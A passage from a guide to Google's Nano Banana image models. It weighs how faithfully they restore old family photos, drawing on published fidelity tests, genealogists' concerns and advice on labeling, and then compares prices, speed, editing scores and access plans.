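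eWeek, also in June 2026, credits some restored pictures to "Google's Nano Banana" without giving a version. Al Tawil's guide does name Nano Banana 2 and recommends it for about 90% of family photos, but reports no results of its own. Controlled tests are a better guide to the model's fidelity than any of these accounts.

### Objections from conservators and genealogists

Some critics object to the idea of restoration itself. PetaPixel's *‘Restoring’ Old Photos With AI Is a Fundamentally Broken Concept* (2026) describes a visit to the Opificio delle Pietre Dure, an art conservation institute in Florence. A scientist there said many staff disliked the word "restoration" because replacing a lost part of a work means adding something the artist didn't make. They preferred to protect what remained. The article applies the same objection to old photographs and gives examples from another company's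 tool, ON1's Restore AI, including a group portrait in which one man became unrecognizable.

ON1 replied that it had sent those examples by mistake and that the tool was meant to be one part of a longer process. PetaPixel answered that better technology wouldn't help, because the missing details still have to come from somewhere. PetaPixel is right about the missing details, but the comparison with paintings is imperfect, because editing a scan leaves the print unchanged, while painting over a damaged fresco changes the only copy.

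Genealogists worry more about what happens when the edited copy replaces the original. Steve Little, the AI program director of the US National Genealogical Society, compared an old photograph of a grandfather with an AI version and concluded that the man in the new picture was not the grandfather (quoted in McCarthy, *AI Does Not “Restore” or “Repair” Photos*). He warned that such convincing fabrications could permanently corrupt the historical record. His example is from June 2025, before the first Nano Banana, but Margaret Thompson's altered face shows that Google's model could cause the same problem. Smaller changes, such as a straightened nose or an upturned corner of the mouth (GPT Family Tree, 2026), may be harder to notice.

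Users of FamilySearch, a website where people attach photographs to a shared family tree, disagreed about whether to ban such pictures. In *Please ban AI generated images*, JonoT argued that a real photograph is evidence of a real moment and that an AI version is fiction. Adrian Bruce replied that a ban on AI would also cover harmless dust removal, and that people can mislead others without AI, for example by attaching a First World War photo to someone who died in the 1880s. Alan E. Brown, an administrator, wanted rules based on the kind of change instead of the tool, which would allow the removal of dust, creases and stains but not colorization or new facial expressions.

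Brown's rule is sensible but hard to apply to Nano Banana 2. JonoT pointed out that generative AI recreates every pixel, so a request to remove a crease can also alter a face. Bruce answered that Photoshop can confine an AI edit to a selected area. Pasting only the repaired areas back into the scan also addresses the problem, but neither method helps people who save the Gemini app's output as is.

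A FamilySearch moderator, sc woz, raised the harder problem that people copy pictures without their labels, and later users treat them as proof. As a compromise, the moderator suggested accepting a labeled AI version only if the original is there too. In guidelines described in KQED's *How AI Could Ruin Documentary Film by Polluting the Truth*, an alliance of archival producers similarly accepts retouching and restoration in documentaries but objects to changes that could mislead the audience.

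The Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy doesn't oppose edited pictures, but it asks people to label them visibly, cite the original, and use them only as illustrations, never to prove identity, time or place. It published this position in November 2025 and includes it in *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Genealogy* (2026).

Allen, by contrast, says one benefit of restoration is that it reveals details of faces and clothing that "help confirm identities". The coalition's position is safer, because if a regimental badge becomes readable only after an edit, the model may have invented it. The edited picture can suggest where to look, but the researcher still has to find the badge in the scan or in another record.

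### Saving and labeling the result

The edited picture should have its own file name, so that nobody mistakes it for the scan or saves over it. Al Tawil's system puts the year, the subject, the type of edit and the model in the name. Robart adds the date of the edit and the name of the original file. For the soldier and his sister, the files could be:

- 1944_soldier-and-sister_SCAN.tif
- 1944_soldier-and-sister_REPAIRED_2026-12-05_NB2.png
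- 1944_soldier-and-sister_COLOR_2026-12-05_NB2.png

A file name can be lost when someone prints the picture or posts it online, so the label also needs to be on the image. Genealogy Tip of the Day's *When You Use AI or Otherwise Enhance a Digital Image* (2025) recommends a line of text at the bottom. A white strip added below the photo leaves room for the text without covering any of the picture. The label for the color version could be "Repaired and colorized with AI, 2026. Green dress matched to the surviving garment. Uniform color from records. Other colors are guesses." An ordinary image editor is best for adding it, because the model would have to redraw the picture again.

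The Gemini app puts a small star in the bottom-right corner of the photo, but Robart notes that people can easily remove it, and Crookes notes that they can crop it out. Google also embeds a SynthID watermark in the picture, which is harder to remove by accident. Someone who receives the photo can upload it to the Gemini app and ask whether Google AI made or edited it. Raisinghani reported in February 2026 that people had used this check more than 20 million times since November.

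The SynthID watermark in a restored family photo can show that a Google model produced the file, but not whether the model removed a scratch or replaced a face. A missing watermark doesn't prove that a photo is unaltered, because the editor may have used another company's tool. Content Credentials can hold more detail, but they are missing from prints and usually from screenshots.

Google's launch announcement doesn't address whether SynthID survives printing and rescanning, which many family photos will go through as they are passed down. Pasting only small repaired areas into the scan may also leave too little of the watermark to detect. A grandchild who finds the picture in 2060 would have to suspect an edit and have a working detector to check for one. A handwritten note on the back of the print, with the location of the original scan, avoids both requirements.

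## How faithful the restored photos are

In the main published test of Nano Banana 2 as a photo restorer, the model usually kept the composition and large shapes, and its results were closer to the originals than those of four specialist programs by two of three standard measures. But it also added a person to one picture, thickened hair, shifted colors and colorized black-and-white photographs without being asked. BGR credited the first Nano Banana with keeping the original details of old photographs, but Nano Banana 2 doesn't always do this.

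Raters liked the results anyway. A model can improve perceptual quality (how good a picture looks) at the expense of fidelity (how closely it keeps to what the original shows), or the reverse.

### The test by Sun, Yin and Dong

*Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (Sun, Yin and Dong, 2026) appeared in April 2026, about two months after the model. Its test pictures came from a larger collection built for an earlier study, *How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration?* (Yin, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

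Some of the pictures are clean images that the researchers damaged with software, so the undamaged originals still exist. They cover 13 kinds of scene, including crowds, hands and feet, text, fabric, buildings, and faces of three sizes. The others have real damage and no clean original. They include old black-and-white photos, old color photos, old film, surveillance images, digitally zoomed images, and images with one of two kinds of blur. Every picture is 1024 by 1024 pixels.

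The four models compared with Nano Banana 2, HYPIR, PiSA-SR, TSD-SR and DiffBIR, are diffusion models designed for restoration. They are strong models, having taken the top four places when Yin and colleagues had people rate 20 models. Dong helped develop HYPIR and DiffBIR, so any bias would probably work against Nano Banana 2.

Sun and colleagues wrote 12 prompts, six short (26 to 30 words) and six long (34 to 47 words). Three of each length included a fidelity instruction, such as "restore facial features without altering identity". The researchers compared the prompts on 35 pictures, ran four of the prompts three times each, and then used a single prompt for the comparison with the specialists.

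### How the measures work

Three of the six measures, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, compare the restored photo with the undamaged original. Yuan and colleagues also used these three for movie titles.

PSNR is easier to understand after converting it back into an error in brightness:

typical error = 255 / 10^(PSNR / 20)

Nano Banana 2 averaged 22.54 dB. Dividing by 20 gives 1.127, 10 to the power 1.127 is about 13.4, and 255 divided by 13.4 is about 19. A typical pixel was therefore off by about 19 of the 255 brightness levels. ("Typical" here means the root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight.)

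PSNR doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose one restored picture is 19 levels too bright everywhere, and another is perfect except for a 195-by-195-pixel square where every pixel is off by 100 levels. Both have a PSNR of about 22.5 dB, but the first looks slightly pale, while the second may have a ruined face.

SSIM compares small windows of the two pictures. For each window, software calculates

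SSIM = (2·mx·my + c1)(2·sxy + c2) / ((mx² + my² + c1)(sx² + sy² + c2))

Here mx and my are the average brightness of the window in each picture, and sx² and sy² are the variances, which measure contrast. The covariance sxy is high when light and dark areas fall in the same places. The small constants c1 and c2 prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows. SSIM usually compares only brightness, so a tie that changes from gray-green to gray-brown may not lower the score.

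LPIPS compares features that a neural network finds, so it is less affected than PSNR when the weave of a jacket moves by a pixel. However, it measures general visual similarity and wasn't designed to tell one person from another.

The other three measures, MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA, are calculated from the restored picture alone. MUSIQ and MANIQA were trained on pictures that people had rated. CLIP-IQA uses the model CLIP to test whether the picture matches words like "good photo" more closely than "bad photo". None of them can detect a wrong face, because they don't compare it with the right one. They also aren't very good at predicting people's opinions of restored pictures. In the ratings that Yin and colleagues collected, their rank correlation with people's scores was only 0.36 to 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match.

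### Nano Banana 2 against specialist models

These are the average scores that Sun and colleagues report. Higher is better except for LPIPS:

| Model | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | MUSIQ | MANIQA | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 22.54 | 0.649 | 0.222 | 68.84 | 0.394 | 0.676 |
| PiSA-SR | 22.74 | 0.633 | 0.237 | 71.28 | 0.468 | 0.681 |
| DiffBIR | 21.86 | 0.602 | 0.273 | 69.97 | 0.478 | 0.685 |
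| TSD-SR | 21.44 | 0.599 | 0.232 | 72.14 | 0.479 | 0.708 |
| HYPIR | 21.31 | 0.622 | 0.240 | 67.10 | 0.407 | 0.582 |

Nano Banana 2 came first on SSIM and LPIPS and second on PSNR. The PSNR difference between it and PiSA-SR amounts to less than half a brightness level per pixel, which is too small to see.

Nano Banana 2 came fourth, last and fourth on the measures that need no original, but it had the highest average when 20 people rated the five models' results for 20 pictures. The people's ratings are a better guide to how the pictures look, because the automatic scores are unreliable. HYPIR, for example, came last on MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA here but first of 20 models when Yin and colleagues asked 56 people.

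The choice of prompt may have lowered Nano Banana 2's scores. Sun and colleagues say they used the prompt that performed best in preliminary experiments, but it ranks 11th of 12 on both PSNR and SSIM in their own table. That prompt averaged a PSNR of 22.27 dB on the pictures used to test prompts, while the best prompt reached 23.36 dB. If even a fifth of that difference had carried over to the main test, Nano Banana 2 would have scored higher than PiSA-SR.

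A more serious limit for anyone restoring old family photos is the kind of damage tested. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS compare a restored picture with its original, so these scores come only from the artificially damaged pictures. Yin and colleagues made that damage by blurring, resizing and compressing clean pictures and adding noise. They deliberately used milder settings than the standard software does, so that enough information would survive, and added no creases, stains, fading or missing corners. The scores are good evidence that Nano Banana 2 can clean up a slightly degraded picture, but weak evidence of how faithfully it restores old, torn photos.

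Sun and colleagues included old photographs in their test but give no separate scores for them. The nearest category with its own scores is old film, where Nano Banana 2 came third on MUSIQ, fourth on MANIQA and second on CLIP-IQA, none of which measures fidelity.

### Small faces

Nano Banana 2 beat all four specialist models on all three measures of closeness to the original for small faces and for hands and feet. On small faces, its PSNR was 23.81, against 22.52 for PiSA-SR. But Sun and colleagues also name small faces, along with dense crowds and heavy damage, as the situations where the model most often invents things.

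Both can be true, because a small face takes up very little of the picture. A face 40 pixels wide and 40 high covers about 0.15% of a 1024-by-1024 image. Suppose the typical error is 19 levels everywhere, and the model then replaces the face with one whose pixels are off by 60 levels. The mean squared error for the whole picture rises from 361 to about 366, which lowers the PSNR by only 0.06 dB, even though a family would notice the wrong face immediately.

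Nano Banana 2 ranked first on SSIM, second on PSNR and third on LPIPS for pictures of text. These scores are averages, so they don't show whether a particular letter is right.

### Why the better-looking picture may be less faithful

Suppose a scratch hides part of an eye. Judging from the rest of the photo, the hidden patch is equally likely to be dark, with a brightness of 60, or light, with a brightness of 180. A program has two reasonable options:

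- It can paint the patch 120, halfway between the two. The error is always 60 levels, so the squared error is 3,600. The patch looks like a gray smudge.
- It can pick 60 or 180 at random. Half the time the error is 0 and half the time it is 120 levels, so the average squared error is 7,200. The patch always looks like part of a real eye.

The sharp guess looks better, but it is completely wrong half the time, and its average squared error is twice as large, which lowers PSNR by 3 dB. Researchers call this conflict between appearance and accuracy the perception–distortion trade-off.

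The trade-off is clear in one of the 12 prompts, which asked for "a clean and detailed photograph" and included no fidelity instruction. It scored best of the 12 on the three measures that don't use the original and worst on the three that do.

The 20 raters faced the same conflict when Sun and colleagues asked them for a single score from 0 to 5 for overall visual quality. Because the question wasn't about fidelity, they favored sharp, rich pictures and seldom took off points for shifted colors or altered backgrounds. In one example, Nano Banana 2 generated an extra person and still received 2.8, the second-highest score of the five models. In an aerial view, it scored 4.3, well ahead of the others, despite inconsistent colors.

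Another reason, for portraits, is that a rater who has never met the person can judge whether a nose looks natural, but not whether it is that person's nose. Specialist programs were producing natural-looking faces that didn't match the person long before Google's models. *Personalized Restoration via Dual-Pivot Tuning* (2023) includes restored faces that have no obvious flaws but have the wrong nose, ears or eye color.

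Giving the model other photos of the same person is a promising way to make restored faces more faithful. *FaceMe* (2025) describes a restoration system that uses features from such photos to guide the repair. Nano Banana 2 also accepts several pictures in one request, so a user could add a clear portrait of the person at about the same age. Nobody seems to have measured whether this helps, and it could cause a new error if the model copies an expression or hairstyle from the added portrait.

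### What goes wrong

Sun and colleagues sort the failures into three types:

| Type | Examples from the test | How easy it is to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted color and tone | A different hue or color strength, although the shapes are right | Easy beside the scan, hard without it |
| Invented content | An extra person, flame-like shapes | Easy if the object is large |
| Excess detail | Very dense hair, extra facial hair, exaggerated texture | Hard, because it looks like a sharper photo |

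Excess detail may be the most troublesome type of error in old portraits, because it is hard to notice. Most people would spot an extra person in a group of five, but a slightly heavier beard looks like a successful repair. The specialist models had less of this problem, and their results were usually less sharp but closer to the colors and fine structure of the damaged picture.

Some of the color shifts may come from the prompt. The main comparison used a prompt with instructions to preserve the content but also for "enhancing colors", and a model that follows the second instruction will change the colors. The repair prompts in the previous chapter leave out such requests for this reason.

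The failures weren't constant. The study also includes pictures in which Nano Banana 2 was both sharper and more faithful than the specialists.

### Do fidelity instructions help?

Fidelity instructions in the prompt probably do make restored photos more faithful, mainly by preventing the worst changes. Sun and colleagues counted severe changes, such as a new object or a badly distorted shape. Prompts without a fidelity instruction produced an average of 2 per 35 pictures, and prompts with one produced 0.5. With six prompts of each type, that is about 12 severe changes in 210 pictures without the instruction (roughly 6%) and 3 in 210 with it (roughly 1.4%).

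A few extra words made a useful improvement, but the number of cases is small, and several may come from the same difficult pictures. The count also left out smaller changes, such as a straighter nose, so the lower rate doesn't mean that 98.6% of the restored photos were faithful.

The effect on the other measures is less consistent:

| Prompts | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no fidelity instruction | 22.52 | 0.662 | 0.228 |
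| Short, with fidelity instruction | 23.15 | 0.669 | 0.216 |
| Long, no fidelity instruction | 22.95 | 0.668 | 0.222 |
| Long, with fidelity instruction | 22.86 | 0.666 | 0.221 |

The fidelity instruction raised PSNR by 0.64 dB in short prompts but lowered it by 0.09 dB in long ones. The drop comes entirely from one long prompt, which the researchers also chose for the main comparison. The other two long prompts with fidelity instructions average 23.15 dB, the same as the long prompts without them.

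Sun and colleagues write that long prompts consistently outperformed short ones, and the averages favor long prompts on all six measures. But the PSNR difference is only 0.07 dB, or about 0.15 brightness levels. The sample also appears to be small, since the statistics in the paper's test of repeated runs fit 35 pictures for the measures that need no original and 21 for those that do. If the prompt scores come from the same 21 pictures, one or two unusual results could produce the PSNR difference.

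Prompt length therefore isn't worth worrying about. Listing the damage and what to keep may make a prompt longer than any in the test, but it gives the model specific information about the photo. All 12 test prompts were generic, so the study doesn't show how well such a list works.

### The same photo, several times

Sun and colleagues ran four of the prompts three times on each picture and used the Friedman test to look for differences. They found a statistically significant difference in 2 of 24 tests and concluded that the model was mostly stable.

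The conclusion may be right, but this test is poor evidence for it. The Friedman test ranks the three runs for each picture from best to worst, then checks whether one run ranks higher than the others across the whole set. There is no reason to expect this, because the runs are identical requests in an arbitrary order. If every photo came out well once and badly twice, and the good results were spread evenly over the three runs, the test would find no significant difference. With a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 1.2 significant results in 24 tests, and two or more would occur about a third of the time if the tests were independent.

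A better test would measure how much the three versions of each picture differ from one another. The differences can be large. In the study's examples, repeated runs on some difficult pictures changed an object's main color, size or structure. The advice to generate several versions and compare them therefore still makes sense, especially for heavily damaged photos.

### Tests of the first Nano Banana and Nano Banana Pro

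The first Nano Banana did poorly in a restoration test by Yin and colleagues, who gave 20 models 354 damaged pictures, 207 of them with real damage. Raters scored each result from 0 to 4 according to whether they would accept it as a finished restoration, and the researchers treated 2 as the lowest acceptable score. Nano Banana averaged 1.40 and came 19th of 20. HYPIR came first with 2.78.

Old photographs had their own scores in this study:

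| Pictures | Nano Banana | HYPIR |
|---|---|---|
| Old photos, black and white | 1.81 | 2.79 |
| Old photos, color | 1.29 | 2.90 |
| Old film | 1.00 | 2.68 |
| Crowds | 0.20 | 2.40 |

These results are a better guide to the first model than the praise for its colorized historical photographs. The prompt probably didn't cause the low scores, because the researchers tried several others and found no consistent improvement.

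The model's most common fault was leaving pictures blurry and short of detail, so its low scores don't mean that it invented something in most photos. It did sometimes add whiskers or railings, or move a pair of shoes. On black-and-white photos it scored 2.52 out of 4 for correct shapes and content, compared with 3.03 for HYPIR. This gap is about half as large as the gap in overall scores.

Nano Banana Pro made sharper pictures but had clear problems with fidelity. In *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?*, Zuo, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested it on 14 tasks, including enlarging pictures and removing blur. On GoPro, a standard set of pictures with motion blur, it had a PSNR of 21.4 dB, a typical error of about 22 brightness levels. The best specialist model had a PSNR of 33.3 dB, or about 5.5 levels.

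Some of the errors would matter a lot in a family photo. Pro invented sharp faces for blurred pedestrians. It changed "GE CANADA" to "OE CANADA". When asked to remove a shadow, it filled the space with a new hand, and when asked to remove haze, it often turned gray skies bright blue. It might make the same mistake with a pale, faded sky in an old print. Pro could restore lettering well if the shapes were still recognizable, but when they weren't, it drew crisp characters that were wrong or didn't exist.

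Zuo and colleagues consider Pro suitable for old photo restoration, casual photography and other uses where appearance matters most, but unsuitable where fidelity is critical. This is fair for a restored photo meant for display, but fidelity is critical when the photo is used for genealogy.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) are more favorable in *RealRestorer*, where they write that Pro can restore pictures while keeping them consistent. Their benchmark has 464 real damaged photographs with no clean originals, so it can test whether a restored photo matches what is still visible in the damaged one, but not whether the model filled the gaps correctly. Its nine kinds of damage include noise, rain and reflections, but not scratches, creases or fading.

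None of these studies tested Nano Banana 2 and Pro on the same pictures. The specialist model DiffBIR appears in three of them, so it can serve as a rough yardstick:

| Study | Google model | Measure | Google model's score | DiffBIR's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Nano Banana | People's rating (0–4) | 1.40 | 2.43 |
| Zuo and colleagues, DIV2K-Val pictures | Nano Banana Pro | PSNR | 20.29 | 23.64 |
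| Zuo and colleagues, RealSR pictures | Nano Banana Pro | PSNR | 23.56 | 24.75 |
| Zuo and colleagues, DRealSR pictures | Nano Banana Pro | PSNR | 23.97 | 26.71 |
| Sun and colleagues | Nano Banana 2 | PSNR | 22.54 | 21.86 |

Nano Banana 2 is the only one of the three that beat DiffBIR in these comparisons. It also had the highest average human rating in a test against the top four models from the earlier ranking, so it is probably a much better restorer than the first Nano Banana.

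Nano Banana 2's apparent lead over Pro is less certain. Pro sometimes added a strip of invented scenery around the edges, which shifts the rest of the picture. A shift of a few pixels sharply lowers PSNR even if every detail is right. On two of the three picture sets, Pro beat DiffBIR on LPIPS, which is less sensitive to small shifts. Sun and colleagues used square pictures of about a million pixels, the number Nano Banana 2 produces by default, so Nano Banana 2 may have had fewer alignment problems. Choosing between the two models for an old photo would require running both on the same scan.

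All of these studies predate Nano Banana 2.1, so its fidelity in restoration is unknown.

### One hundred copies

Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) showed in *Banana100* how quickly small errors build up when someone feeds each result back into Nano Banana Pro. They asked the model for an exact replica of a picture, then for a copy of that copy, and so on for 100 steps. Using 13 starting pictures and many variations of the procedure, they produced 28,000 images.

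The damage became obvious after about 5 to 10 steps. Noise spread over the pictures, some turned greenish, and fine textures disappeared. In a grid of cartoon portraits that originally had four eye colors, the model began to lose colors at the second step, and within five steps only red and blue were left.

Noise built up over successive edits even when the researchers asked the model to remove it at each step, or kept all the edits in one conversation where the clean original was still available. Having the model turn a picture black and white and then color it again didn't stop the decline in quality. Some methods that rebuilt the picture from simplified colors and outlines avoided the noise but lost much of the content.

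Of 23 automatic quality measures that need no original for comparison, 21 failed to detect the decline consistently, including MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA. One measure, BRISQUE, where lower is better, improved from 34.1 to −9.8 after 20 copies of a picture, although the last copy was covered in noise. The summaries of Pro's reasoning first mentioned noise or other visible flaws only after an average of 20 to 37 steps, depending on the picture.

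Tang and colleagues also had Nano Banana 2 copy 12 of the pictures 20 times each, with reasoning turned off. Its copies degraded too, but in a different way, gaining wrinkles that followed the outlines of objects.

The starting pictures were all AI-generated and included no realistic human faces, so the experiment can't show how many edits it would take to make a relative unrecognizable. Still, Pro's damage became obvious after about five edits, which is a good reason to limit a restoration to two or three.

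## Choosing a model and settings for each job

Nano Banana 2.1 is the model to try first for most new work, because it costs half as much as Nano Banana 2 and Google says it edits more carefully. Pro is still worth paying for when the model has to supply facts or combine several pictures. Restoring old photos is the only job for which Nano Banana 2 is still a clear choice, because its fidelity has been tested and 2.1's hasn't.

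The first Nano Banana is no longer a good choice for any of these jobs. It costs slightly more per image than 2.1, and Google advises people still using it to move to Nano Banana 2 Lite. Lite is fine for a quick picture with a few words in it, but Google warns that it isn't optimized for several input pictures or a series of edits.

### Price per image

These are the prices for developers, in US dollars. The figures for the four older models come from the list that Google published in August 2026:

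| Model | 512px | 1K | 2K | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | – | 0.039 | – | – |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | – | 0.034 | – | – |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.151 |
| Nano Banana Pro | – | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.240 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | – | 0.034 | about 0.050 | about 0.076 |

The 1K price for 2.1 comes from *Nano Banana 2.1 de Google* (Blanco, 2026). The 2K and 4K prices are estimates that assume 2.1 uses as many tokens per image as Nano Banana 2, at half the price per token. They are consistent with *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1* (Loupia, 2026), which reports that Google halved the price per image for developers.

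Nano Banana 2's 512px image has a quarter of the pixels of a 1K image but costs two thirds as much, so it saves little on drafts, and a 1K draft from 2.1 is cheaper. With Pro, 1K and 2K cost the same, so choosing 1K saves no money.

Google charges extra for thinking tokens, at $3 per million for Nano Banana 2 and $12 for Pro. *Nano Banana 2.1 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price page on *ModelIndex.ai*, lists $7.50 per million output tokens for 2.1, the same as Google's text price for the base model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. At that rate, the 3.3 cents that 2.1 saves on a 1K image would pay for about 4,450 thinking tokens. A request that needs more than that could cost more on 2.1 than on Nano Banana 2 with minimal thinking.

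### The cost of a poster in ten languages

Suppose a festival wants its poster in ten languages and generates three attempts at each. That makes 30 images:

| Model | 1K | 2K | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | $1.17 | – | – |
| Nano Banana 2 | $2.01 | $3.03 | $4.53 |
| Nano Banana Pro | $4.02 | $4.02 | $7.20 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | $1.01 | about $1.51 | about $2.27 |

Sending the original poster with every request adds only a few cents, but thinking adds more. If each image took 2,000 thinking tokens, the batch would cost another $0.18 on Nano Banana 2, $0.45 on 2.1 and $0.72 on Pro. For jobs that can wait, Google's Batch API halves the price of the four older models. The 4K batch on Nano Banana 2 would then cost about $2.28.

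All of these sums are small beside the cost of checking the posters. If a proofreader earns $30 an hour and needs five minutes per poster, each check costs $2.50. The useful figure is then

cost per usable poster = (price of image + cost of checking it) / share of attempts that pass

Suppose 80% of the posters from 2.1 pass at 2K. Counting only image prices, Pro would cost more per passing poster even if all of its posters passed, because its images cost about 2.7 times as much. With the proofreader's time included, Pro breaks even if about 83% of its posters pass. Price is therefore a weak reason to prefer one model over another for anything that a person will check, though it matters for a shop that makes thousands of images and checks only a few.

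### Waiting time, thinking and search

Nano Banana 2 takes 4 to 6 seconds per image and is about four times as fast as Pro, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*. That puts Pro at roughly 16 to 24 seconds. Thirty posters made in sequence would take two to three minutes on Nano Banana 2 and 8 to 12 on Pro. The article doesn't give the resolution or thinking level behind its timings, and a 4K image with high thinking probably takes longer. For 2.1, Google's developer guide lists only "Flash-level speed", without a time in seconds. Gangwar reported Google's claim that 2.1 runs nearly as fast in Google Pics as the previous model.

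The hosting company Vercel recommends setting Nano Banana 2 to minimal thinking for simple prompts and high for complex diagrams, exact positioning and pictures with many elements. This suggests minimal thinking for a greeting card and high for a labeled diagram. For Nano Banana 2.1, the default medium level is a reasonable start for everything except dense pages.

Search is worth switching on only when the model needs information it lacks. Nano Banana 2's knowledge ends in January 2025, so an infographic on anything later needs either search or facts supplied by the user. Nano Banana 2 can search for text and pictures, while Google's price list includes only ordinary web search for Pro. Picture search should help with a particular building or a rare bird. It is better left off for an old family photo, since a picture from the web could introduce details that aren't in the scan.

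The first 5,000 searches a month are free, and after that Google charges $14 per 1,000, or 1.4 cents each. One request can trigger several searches, and three would cost more than a 1K image from 2.1. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* still listed the same rate in December 2026, with the free allowance shared across all Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models.

### Sizes and uploads

Nano Banana 2 and Pro offer the same 15 picture shapes, from square to strips eight times as long as they are wide. Both accept up to 14 pictures in one request. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)* and *Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro)* list limits that affect old photos. On Google Cloud, neither model accepts TIFF files or direct uploads larger than 7 MB.

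A 10-by-15-centimeter color scan at 600 dots per inch is about 25 MB before compression, and even as a PNG it may well be over the limit. The simplest solution is to keep the TIFF as the master copy and upload a high-quality JPEG. Developers can also put the file in Google's cloud storage, where the limit is 30 MB.

Nano Banana 2 also uses 1,120 tokens for an uploaded picture, while Pro uses 560. If those counts reflect how much detail each model takes in, Nano Banana 2 has more information about the photo when it restores it. But the counts may only be a billing convention, so this is at most a small reason to choose Nano Banana 2.

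### Editing scores

Google DeepMind published these Elo scores for editing in February 2026:

| Type of edit | Nano Banana 2 | With thinking and search | Pro | Nano Banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1047 ± 9 | 1065 ± 9 | 1051 ± 10 | 913 ± 9 |
| Character | 1049 ± 7 | 1056 ± 7 | 1050 ± 8 | 952 ± 7 |
| Creative | 1031 ± 7 | 1023 ± 7 | 1004 ± 7 | 976 ± 7 |
| Object or environment | 1018 ± 8 | 1029 ± 8 | 1042 ± 10 | 945 ± 8 |
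| One to three input pictures | 1016 ± 8 | 1037 ± 8 | 1056 ± 12 | 919 ± 9 |
| Style | 1031 ± 7 | 1045 ± 7 | 1045 ± 9 | 862 ± 8 |

With thinking and search on, Nano Banana 2 leads Pro by 14 Elo points on general editing. That lead is barely more than the combined margin of error of about 13 points, and on the usual Elo scale it means raters would prefer Nano Banana 2 52% of the time. The first Nano Banana is far behind in every row.

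Pro's clearest lead is in the test with up to three input pictures, where it is 40 points ahead of plain Nano Banana 2, enough for raters to prefer it about 56% of the time. Turning on thinking and search in Nano Banana 2 cuts the lead to 19 points. This row is the most useful for someone colorizing a portrait with a photo of the surviving dress as a reference. Pro also leads by 24 points when editing objects and surroundings.

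None of these gaps is large, and the card doesn't include the test prompts. Raters may have judged edits such as swapping a sofa or changing the weather, which have little in common with repairing a crease across a face in an old photo.

At launch, Artificial Analysis rated Nano Banana 2 at 1,233 and Pro at 1,250, a 17-point gap that means people would choose Pro about 52% of the time. These ratings predate OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's 2.1, so they don't show which model leads now.

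Some regular users see a bigger difference. *Google launches Nano Banana 2 Lite for fast AI images*, an article on the technology site The Decoder, reports that the site's editors still mostly used Pro because its image quality and reliability with prompts tended to beat both Nano Banana 2 and GPT Image 2. This is an impression rather than a test, but the editors make pictures for work and had the cheaper model available.

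### Getting access to Pro

When Google released Nano Banana 2, Raisinghani reserved Pro for work that needs the greatest factual accuracy. Google's infographics test suggests that Nano Banana 2 can match Pro's accuracy with thinking and search turned on, so it makes sense to try those settings before paying for Pro.

Free users of the Gemini app lost access to Pro in the change. 9to5Google reported that in early 2026 they could make three Pro images a day. From February, only subscribers could use Pro, and only by regenerating a picture through the three-dot menu. Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*, a help page from April 2026, describes making an image with Nano Banana 2, clicking "More" below it, then clicking "Redo with Pro". Google suggests this especially for text and infographics.

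In May 2026 the daily limits for each plan were:

| Plan | Images with Nano Banana 2 | Redone with Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 20 | None |
| Google AI Plus | 50 | 50 |
| Google AI Pro | 100 | 100 |
| Google AI Ultra | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Google warns that the limits change often. The festival's 30 posters would have taken a free user two days. A subscriber who had used up the day's Nano Banana 2 images couldn't redo any more images with Pro either.

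Google doesn't say on the help page whether Pro starts again from the uploaded picture or works from Nano Banana 2's version. Pro may repeat mistakes from that version, so for an old photo it is safer to compare Pro's result with the scan than with the first attempt.

Google still offered Pro to developers after releasing 2.1. In the October version of its image guide, it calls Pro the "premium choice" for the most complex visual tasks, and Google Cloud lists 28 May 2027 as the earliest date it may retire the model. It is less certain whether the Gemini app kept "Redo with Pro" after 2.1 arrived, because both help pages are from the spring. Subscribers can check by opening the menu under any new image.

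Developers need a paid account for all of these models. Google's price list has no free tier for any of them, and Fortin and Alessio noted at launch that even AI Studio requires a paid key for Nano Banana 2.

### What Nano Banana 2.1 changes

The lower price is the most certain improvement. According to Blanco, Google also claims that 2.1 beats the earlier models in every respect. But Google still recommends Pro for the hardest tasks, which would be odd if the claim included Pro. The February editing scores can't be used to test the claim because they don't cover 2.1.

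For translation and restoration, the most valuable improvement would be fewer unrequested changes. Loupia reports that 2.1 retouches a specific area of a photo more finely, though some limitations remain. Since December 2025, Gemini app users have been able to mark an area by drawing on an uploaded picture. A mark shows the model where to work, but it doesn't necessarily prevent changes outside that area. Google DeepMind lists among Nano Banana 2's weaknesses that it follows such marks only partially.

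Users can test this on their own pictures by placing the result over the original in an image editor, at the same size, and setting the upper layer's blend mode to "Difference", which turns identical pixels black. If the edit was confined to the marked area, everything outside it will be almost black, with only a faint, even haze from resizing and compression. If the outline of a face or a letter shows up outside that area, the model has redrawn it.

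Someone whose prompts work well on Nano Banana 2 doesn't need to switch to 2.1 immediately. Google Cloud doesn't plan to retire Nano Banana 2 before 28 May 2027, and a prompt that produces a clean menu on one model may not do so on the other. Running ten old requests through 2.1 costs about 34 cents at 1K and would show whether those prompts still work.

### Four jobs

The lack of tests for 2.1 matters little for a poster, a menu or a dense page whose wording the user supplies, because a careful proofreader will catch a bad result from any model.

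Pro is worth a few extra cents when the model chooses the facts for an infographic, because it has a better record with missing facts and with charts. If Pro isn't available, 2.1 with high thinking and search is the next best option.

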